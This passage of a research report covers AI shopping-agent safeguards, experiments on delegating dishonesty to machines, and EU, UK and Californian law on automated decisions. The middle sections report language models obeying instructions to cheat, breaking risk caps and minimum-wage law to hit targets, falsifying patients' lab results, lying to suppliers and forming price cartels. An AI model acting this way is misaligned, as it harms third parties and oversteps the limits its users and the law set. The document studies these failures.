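*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported in late November that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. The share who have let an agent complete a purchase is probably smaller still, since people who trust an agent may have trouble finding a shop that accepts one. Wahba describes the holiday season as more of a trial run for these agents than a full launch.

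Estimates of how many people use AI for shopping advice vary with the question. McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* reports that 19% of people used AI to discover or decide on brands, products or services, based on a February 2026 survey of 4,008 people. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) found in April that 42% of millennials had used AI for shopping, compared with 13% of baby boomers. According to PPC Land, a survey by the advertising company RTB House found that 63% of Americans used AI to turn a need into at least a general list of products. Guo and colleagues cite a 693% rise in visits to American retail sites from AI tools during the 2025 holidays, though this growth started from a small base and doesn't show how many visits led to purchases.

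The reluctance to delegate resembles Sunstein's finding on predictive shopping that most people preferred to choose for themselves. It also has a practical basis, since people save little effort by asking an AI if they have to check all its answers. Gartner (2026) found that 54% of people who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information wasted their time.

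Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that people reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest. Not every rejection is a mistake by the assistant, because someone who wants one pair of earbuds will reject four from a list of five, so 40% is too low an estimate of the assistants' accuracy. But an agent that pays has to get its first choice right, and in the first example of this report, acting without asking became worthwhile only at 96% accuracy.

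### What the safeguards miss

A spending limit is the simplest protection. It stops an agent from buying $900 earbuds, but not from buying the wrong earbuds for $249. Sellers can also still exploit the agent within the limit. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" label offset a 92% price increase with Claude Sonnet 4, so a seller with that label could raise a product's price from $130 to almost $250 without losing sales. A limit on each purchase also does little to stop many small purchases from adding up, so the shopper needs a limit on the total as well, as with the daily limits on rent changes.

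Asking for confirmation above a certain price protects against expensive mistakes, but the right threshold depends on how reliable the agent is. If a buyer who keeps an unwanted item loses its full price, then by the earlier cost calculation, an agent that is right 99% of the time should ask about anything over $95. One that is right 90% of the time should ask about anything over $5, and one that is right half the time should always ask. If a company sets one threshold for every kind of purchase, its agent will ask too often about items it chooses reliably, such as printer paper, and too rarely about items it often gets wrong, such as clothes.

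Asking shoppers to confirm a purchase works only if they can judge what the agent has found. A screen with the chosen earbuds, the price and a "buy" button doesn't show that the agent took the first offer it received. Showing the runner-up and the reason for rejecting it would help more, although Guo and colleagues' blender problem could then arise. People may also start approving purchases without reading if they are asked often.

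Signed mandates are a way to prove what a shopper authorised. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's payment protocol for agents, which uses cryptographically signed mandates so that a bank or shop can detect whether anyone has altered the authorisation. Google developed the protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. When it launched the protocol in September 2025, it described two main cases. Shoppers who are present sign the exact cart and price, while those who are away sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline.

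A mandate for an exact cart would expose an agent that later switched the product, but one for "the best wireless earbuds under $250" would permit almost any earbuds, including those of a seller who had manipulated the agent. The broader mandate could even weaken the shopper's position in a dispute, because the company could produce a signed record showing that the purchase was within the rules.

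Cancellation periods can help shoppers undo an agent's mistakes. Consumers in the European Union generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but the right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates, which are among the most commonly suggested purchases for agents. The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online order. Even where the right exists, someone has to notice the mistake and send the item back. An agent could make returns easier by arranging them itself, which would be a useful test of whether it serves the shopper or the seller.

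Who pays for an agent's wrong purchase depends partly on what went wrong. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, a rule designed for cases such as stolen cards. A shopper who gave an agent a card and told it to buy earbuds has presumably authorised the charge, even if the agent chose badly. If the earbuds don't match their description, the seller is responsible under ordinary consumer law. If the description was accurate and the agent misread it, the shopper may have to rely on the agent supplier's terms. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, Bartholomew (2026) argues that the law needs updating for automated commerce.

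Regulators can act against companies that mislead shoppers through an agent. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. A fine could deter a company from disguising advertisements as advice, but it would do less to help a shopper whose agent bought the wrong earbuds, especially if the error happened without any intent to mislead.

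A sensible rule would make the agent's supplier pay for errors that anyone can check, such as exceeding the price limit, ordering two pairs or buying earbuds that don't work with an iPhone. The supplier sees the same errors across many customers and can fix them, while each shopper sees only one. The shopper would still bear the risk of disliking the sound. The rule would require the supplier to keep a record of the request, the options and the agent's reasons, much like the "auditable decision traces" that Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose. Suppliers might respond by making their agents ask more questions before buying, which would be reasonable when an agent fails half its tasks.

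All these safeguards protect the shopper from the agent or the seller, but none protects a seller whom the agent deceives, for example by claiming a student discount for someone who isn't a student. The shopper who gets the lower price has little reason to complain.

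## Experiments on cheating when a machine acts for a person

An agent that falsely claims a student discount cheats for the shopper's benefit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them, and whether the machine complies.

### Ten die rolls and three ways to delegate them

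In the die-roll task, a participant sees a die roll, reports it, and earns the reported number in cents. Everyone in these experiments saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a 6 every time earned 60.

The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report all ten. Those who delegated used one of three methods:

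- **Rules.** They stated which number the program should report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always 6. The program then altered new rolls in a similar way.
- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program raised randomly chosen reports until the total reached a target that depended on the dial.

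A second study of 801 people let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. The table counts only the ones who did.

| Method | People in first study | People in second study | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Training data | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

The figure for the dial needs some care because every position except "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating. Someone who turned the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance (14%) of counting as honest, which is close to the result. But random choices would have put only a sixth of the cheaters at "maximize profit", whereas between a third and a half of them chose it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest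 behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of the categories.

The 95% may be a little high. The rolls appeared on a screen, so participants could guess that the researchers knew the true numbers, and people tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private.

### Profiting without asking for it

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule for false reports knows exactly what they are asking for, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Scientific American reports that in a later experiment with written instructions, one participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

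Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer, which fits this explanation. But vagueness can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers hadn't expected, so handing over the act seems to matter too. The researchers also predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vague, but about half did so whichever method they had. People apparently used the cover that a vague method gave them but didn't delegate more often to get it. Questions about guilt and other moral emotions produced no clear pattern, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

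The dial may also have led people to think that maximizing profit was acceptable, because one end was labeled "maximize profit." Changing the label to "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but that label also implies that pursuing profit is acceptable.

The third study partly supports this reading. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. By their own account, only about 25% asked for any cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%, still well below the 85% or so who cheated with the dial. The opportunity to be vague may therefore matter less than a menu that offers profit as a goal.

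### Who takes the blame

Nobody could punish the participants in the die-roll task, so they had only their consciences to worry about. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied delegation as a way to avoid punishment. They put Swiss students in groups of four and let player A divide 20 points. A could give everyone five, or keep nine, give player B nine and give the other two one each. A could also make B choose between these divisions. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

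When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when punishment was impossible and 56% when it was possible.

A machine has no points to lose, so a closer comparison is the version of the game in which A could delegate to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. A lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die therefore removed about 36% of the punishment, while delegating to a person removed 69%.

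Blame doesn't always shift this easily. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce an unfair decision that someone else had made, and recipients punished both people more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

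Setting only a vague goal may still protect whoever sets it from blame. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack banks. Participants' blame ratings averaged 94 for the person and 25 for the AI. The AI's low rating may partly reflect a reluctance to blame machines, so a human who set the same goal might be blamed more.

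### Human agents often refused

The second half of the Nature paper concerns the agents. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, and to GPT-4. They then repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and declared their income, and a 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute gives these figures for instructions that asked for as much cheating as possible:

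| Task | Human agents who obeyed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

In a further test with die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

People asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from machines. There was no clear difference in the die-roll task, and in the tax game people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Human and machine agents differed more in how often they obeyed. An employee who receives a dishonest instruction can decide not to follow it, so a company that replaces the employee with software loses the chance that somebody will refuse. The experiment may overstate that loss, since refusing cost these agents 50 cents at most and an employee might fear losing their job.

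Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings. The general one was that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a more specific one was that misreporting is dishonest, and the strictest was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the background instructions a company writes for a model.

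The strict ban at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only warning that usually stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating, though every warning worked on GPT-4. In the tax game, milder warnings at the end of the user's message also led to mostly honest reports, except with Llama. People who want to cheat won't add a ban to their own request, but software could add it automatically. The company would then have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

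### Do newer models behave better?

Some newer models resist requests to cheat, though they were tested on different tasks. The task clearly matters, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed nearly every request to cheat on die rolls but resisted much worse requests in *I must delete the evidence* (2026). That study told 16 models to protect a company's profits and tested whether they would help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted.

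A model that refuses an openly dishonest request may still cheat to reach a goal. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models economic jobs, including managing investments under a cap on risky holdings. None exceeded the cap when the user asked them to, but when they had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of the decisions they carried out, and two others did so in more than 30%. This case was extreme, since most of the models broke more rules overall when a user asked them to, but it closely resembles the dial because the user sets a goal and never mentions cheating.

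In another job, the models set wages. When they could meet the cost target only by paying less than the legal minimum, five of the eight did so at least some of the time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. All eight obeyed the law when the target could be met legally.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared firm demands with softer pressure in 40 scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Across all scenarios, GPT-5.5 committed serious violations in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed none.

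Averaged across the 12 models, the violation rate was 33% when the instructions demanded a result and 29% when they only described its benefits. Hinting at a result would therefore lead to almost as much cheating as demanding it. When asked afterwards, models often rated their own actions as unethical, so a check before they act might prevent some violations.

Later versions of Claude aren't reliably more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated vending business, although earlier versions had deceived others and Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports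 that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

### From cents to taxes and prices

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. Earlier research has linked behaviour in the task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, but in those studies people acted for themselves. Cheating on a real tax return offers a larger gain, which encourages it, but also carries a risk of prosecution, which discourages it. Delegating to a machine may also leave a written record of the instruction, which should discourage some people from cheating.

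The tax game comes closest to a replication, but the same team ran it and it tested only written instructions. Nobody has yet shown that the dial's large effect extends to taxes or prices.

Field evidence is weaker still. The Max Planck Institute mentions a ride-hailing algorithm that encouraged drivers to relocate so that a shortage would push up fares, and German petrol stations whose software seemed to change prices in parallel with nearby competitors. Rent-setting software similarly spreads responsibility between the landlord who wants more revenue and the program that picks the rent. These cases show how a profit goal can lead to harm that nobody ordered. To test the effect of delegation, researchers would need to know what the same managers would have done if they had made the decisions themselves.

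Some experiments find no harm from delegation, or even a benefit. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly let a language model decide for them did so 41% of the time, yet payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. These results count against the broad claim that people become more selfish whenever they act through a machine, but they don't contradict the die-roll experiments, which offered money for lying.

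### What the screen should ask

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, perhaps as the default. In both the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

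The advice about interfaces has good support in one respect, because the first study assigned the methods at random. The gap between 75% honesty with rules and 15% with the dial is therefore an effect of the interface rather than of different people choosing different methods. But the two methods differ in more than vagueness, and the study didn't test an improved dial.

One way to do so would be to show people the result before they confirm it, such as "this setting will report 60, and your rolls add up to 35". If honesty rose to about 75%, vagueness was probably the main problem. If it stayed near 15%, people were willing to cheat openly once the dial made it an option. A shopping agent could similarly show the shopper any claim it is about to make for them, such as that they are a student. The shopper would then have to approve any false claim, even if the agent handled the rest of the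 purchase alone.

Companies may have little commercial reason to add such a screen. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

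## Credit scores and the legal right to a human decision

Responsibility can become unclear even when nobody means to cheat. If a bank turns down a loan application because of a low credit score, it can say that the refusal was due to the score, while the agency that produced the score can say that the bank decided. In the European Union, it matters legally who or what made the decision, because people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone.

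### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to Mondaq, it assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. SCHUFA sends the resulting score to lenders, who use it when deciding whether to lend.

A bank refused a loan to an applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also denied having made any decision. According to National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm to OQ came from the independent decision of the company using the score.

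If that argument had succeeded, OQ could have ended up with no explanation from anyone. The bank would have been responsible for the decision, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duty to explain an automated decision that it hadn't made.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind the ruling, that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

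The Court gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, and a high refusal rate alone can't show how much a lender relies on it. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and 10% of those with high scores, its decisions probably depend heavily on the score. A bank that refuses 95% of the first group and 90% of the second lends to few applicants, whatever their score. Even the first pattern could arise if loan officers studied each applicant's income and debts and made the same decisions without relying on the score. A regulator would need to know what the officers read before deciding and how often they lent to people with low scores.

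Under the ruling, the same credit score can be an automated decision when one bank uses it but not when another does, and the agency may not know how each bank uses the score.

The CJEU didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. As Michalsons explains, it sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. The CJEU seriously doubted that the exemption was compatible with EU law.

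### What Article 22 covers

The right to a human decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Since the SCHUFA ruling, "decision" has included a calculation that somebody else acts on, as well as the final yes or no. The decision still has to concern a particular person, so a forecast of next month's demand for loans wouldn't count.

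"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to interpret. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision counts as solely automated unless an employee with the authority and competence to change the result plays more than a token role in it. The authorities rejected the literal reading, which would put any decision that an employee had touched, however briefly, outside Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, accordingly defines a solely automated decision as one taken without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that doesn't appear in Article 22.

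The SCHUFA ruling makes the bank employee's role less important. Nobody at SCHUFA assessed OQ individually, so the score was fully automated, even if a loan officer later confirmed the refusal. But the Court was dealing with a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning is less certain to cover a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee confirm them, though it would be strange if a bank could avoid the rule by doing its own scoring.

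A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the loss of a benefit or the end of a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Article 22 protects people even if they don't object. The phrase "right not to be subject to" could suggest that they must, but Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle.

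### The exceptions and the rights that come with them

A company may still make such a decision by machine if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

A bank can use these exceptions more easily than a credit agency can, because the bank is about to sign a contract with the applicant, while SCHUFA usually has no contract with the people it scores. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller (a company that decides how and why to use the data), so an agency might try to rely on the bank's contract. Otherwise it needs consent or a national law, which is why the German exemption mattered so much.

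When a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Human intervention here means human review on request, after the machine has decided.

A company owes people these rights only if its decisions fall under Article 22. A lender that openly automates its decisions must offer a review by a person on request, but Article 22 doesn't require this of a lender whose employees really do assess each application. A lender therefore has a reason to employ someone who approves whatever the software recommends. If nobody notices that the approval is automatic, applicants lose the right to a review without getting a real human decision.

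### What explanation a refused customer is owed

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know why it was made. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025 on what that phrase means.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Somebody in her position can't tell whether the agency used the wrong data, the operator set an extreme threshold or one of them made a mistake.

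The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. Giving people a complicated formula would not be enough, because few could follow it. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

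Suppose an operator accepts customers with 60 points or more, and a customer has 57 after losing 4 points for each of two recent changes of address. A useful explanation would tell her that she was 3 points short and that one fewer move would have raised her score to 61. If she had in fact moved only once, she could then show that the record was wrong. The operator wouldn't have to reveal the rest of its scoring system. An honest explanation is harder to give when hundreds of factors interact, because several different changes might each have reversed the result.

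If a company argues that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the customer's interests against the company's.

### A loan, a rent and a video

Article 22 covers some, but not all, of the automatic actions in the earlier cases. The SCHUFA ruling settles the question for the loan. The other answers below apply the text of Article 22 to a landlord and a video platform operating in the EU, and a court could disagree with them.

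| Automatic action | About a particular person? | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a loan because of a credit score | Yes | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score | Yes | Yes |
| Software sets the rent for any new tenant | No | Yes, with auto-accept | Possibly | Probably not |
| Software sets a renewal rent from a tenant's own data | Yes | Yes, with auto-accept | Depends on the increase | Possibly |
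| A platform plays the next video | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Probably not |

A new tenant's rent may matter far more to them than a €10 phone contract, but it doesn't meet the first condition because the landlord hasn't made a decision about that tenant. Software like RealPage's sets the rent for the apartment, and every applicant gets the same quote.

A renewal is different, because RealPage's models also estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew. If a landlord used that estimate to charge one tenant more than the neighbours and let the software approve the increase, all three conditions could be met. A €5 monthly increase probably wouldn't be significant, but one that forced the tenant to move probably would be.

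The video easily meets the first two conditions because the platform chooses it for one viewer, using that viewer's data, with no employee involved. But a single clip has no legal effect, lasts perhaps 20 seconds and ends when the viewer closes the app. The 2018 guidelines treat most targeted advertising similarly, with exceptions such as advertising that exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. A feed that played a series of videos about self-harm to a depressed teenager might therefore come closer to qualifying.

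The harm that regulators allege against TikTok comes from watching hundreds of clips in a row. Article 22 is a poor fit for this kind of harm because each decision to show a clip is trivial on its own. The Digital Services Act fits better because it covers the whole system, and it also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

### British and Californian definitions

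The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for human involvement or list the tasks it must include, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

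The Act's bigger change was to replace a general prohibition on automated decisions with a general permission, subject to safeguards. British companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, because the stricter limits now apply mainly to sensitive data. But they must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

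The California privacy agency's regulations apply to technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A company substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

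An earlier Californian draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. That was close to the test in SCHUFA, where the score counted as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The agency narrowed the definition after businesses objected. Under the final version, a decision falls outside the rules if a qualified employee studies the score and the rest of the file, even if the decision usually follows the score.

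| | European Union | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as automated | A decision "based solely" on automated processing, including a score on which others draw strongly | No meaningful human involvement | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, usually with a right to opt out |
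| Position in December 2026 | In force since 2018 | In force since February 2026 | Regulations in force, but compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 |

The Californian rules cover decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. They clearly don't cover autoplay, and they may not cover a rent quote unless it amounts to denying someone a home. Companies must notify people before using the technology for these decisions, but they often don't have to offer an opt-out if they let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules may do little for someone in OQ's position, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal law.

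### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

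The proposal also changed the contract exception, which requires an automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. On a strict reading, an automated refusal is never necessary if an employee could have assessed the application. The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a human could have made the decision, which would have removed the main objection to banks automating the work of their loan officers.

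The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed an early compromise draft that dropped it. The Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions in the article itself but brings back part of the change in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. The recital clarifies that "necessary" doesn't mean that only a machine could make the decision.

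The May 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that if several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". Banks would therefore get much of what the Commission had offered them on this point. A landlord who sets renewal rents by machine might too, if a court agreed that the decision was necessary for the new lease.

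None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the original Article 22 still applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February, too late for the end-of-2026 deadline that the EU's national leaders had set for agreement on all such packages. A joint draft by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that Parliament's political groups were still far apart.

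### Does the rule block useful automation?

Businesses argue that Article 22 makes them pay for human work that benefits nobody. Online applicants often want an answer in seconds, and a consistent rule may treat them more evenly than many loan officers with different habits. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat from the Commission's GDPR simplifications a step in completely the wrong direction.

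To see when the cost of human assessment matters, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for small loans, accepts 700 and earns €15 on each loan, or €10,500 in total. An employee costs €40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to assess an application properly, so each assessment costs €10.

| When a human assesses the application | Assessments | Cost | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | €10,000 | 95% |
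| Before every refusal | 300 | €3,000 | 29% |
| When a refused applicant asks (5% do) | 15 | €150 | 1% |

If the law required the first arrangement, the lender would probably stop offering small loans or charge more for them, which would hurt the applicants the requirement was meant to protect. The same €10 would hardly matter on a loan that earned €3,000. The objection is therefore strongest for small, frequent decisions. Those are also the least likely to count as significant, though the €10 phone contract shows that a small sum doesn't guarantee an exemption.

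The third arrangement is roughly what the contract exception allows now, and what British law allows more generally. It costs the lender little because few applicants ask for a review. If 60 of the 300 refusals were mistakes, at least 45 would stand, even if the employee corrected every mistake they reviewed. Some applicants won't know they can ask, and others will go to another lender. A lender could review more of the mistakes at moderate cost by having an employee assess refusals close to the threshold, without waiting for a request.

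Uncertainty is also costly for businesses, because a company that misjudges whether its employees' involvement is meaningful can face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving people too little information about profiling. Businesses can reasonably ask for a clearer line than "draws strongly". Clearer wording about necessity would help them without determining how many people get a human review.

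### Does a signature defeat the right?

The opposite worry is that companies can satisfy the law with a person who contributes nothing to the decision. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* asks who is really deciding when a recruiter can reject someone with a single click and the software seldom gives grounds to overrule it. The candidate sees a letter from the recruiter and can't tell whether anyone read the application.

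All three legal systems reject, in principle, human involvement that is purely nominal, but they differ in how easily anyone could prove that it was. California's test is the most concrete, because an investigator can check whether an employee had training, access to the file and permission to change the result. Britain's is more flexible, which may help it cover unforeseen arrangements but also leaves more to argue about. Under SCHUFA, the test is how much the outcome depended on the score, which avoids part of the problem because a bank can't escape it just by adding a signature.

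No legal definition guarantees that a human reviewer will do the job well. An employee can have the training, the file and the authority, and still approve everything because of automation bias or a target of 60 files an hour. The EU AI Act's separate duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them doesn't guarantee good review either. Whether reviewers catch errors is more an empirical question than a matter of legal drafting.

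Some of that evidence may come from regulators. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Investigators could ask employers how long recruiters spend on each candidate and how often they overrule the software. An overrule rate near zero would be suspicious, but it could also mean that the software is good. To tell the difference, investigators could put applications with known errors through the normal process and count how many the recruiters notice.

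## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the value of a human reviewer

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Software made some of the findings alone, and an official was involved in others. The state later re-examined the findings that nobody had appealed, which allows a rare but imperfect comparison of automatic decisions with reviewed ones.

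### How silence became fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for mismatches between what people reported when claiming benefits and what their employers reported. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, or fixed sequences of if-then rules, supplied by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency.

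When MiDAS detected a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the rules treated them as having lied on purpose, but the form didn't warn them of this. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to check the online account where the questionnaire had been sent.

Replying to the form didn't always clear a claimant. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes a state audit on the form's two questions. The first asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the second asked why they thought they were entitled to benefits. Under the rules, a claimant who answered "no" to the first question had still committed fraud if they ticked any of three particular answers to the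 second. The auditors doubted that needing the money, for example, was enough to prove intent.

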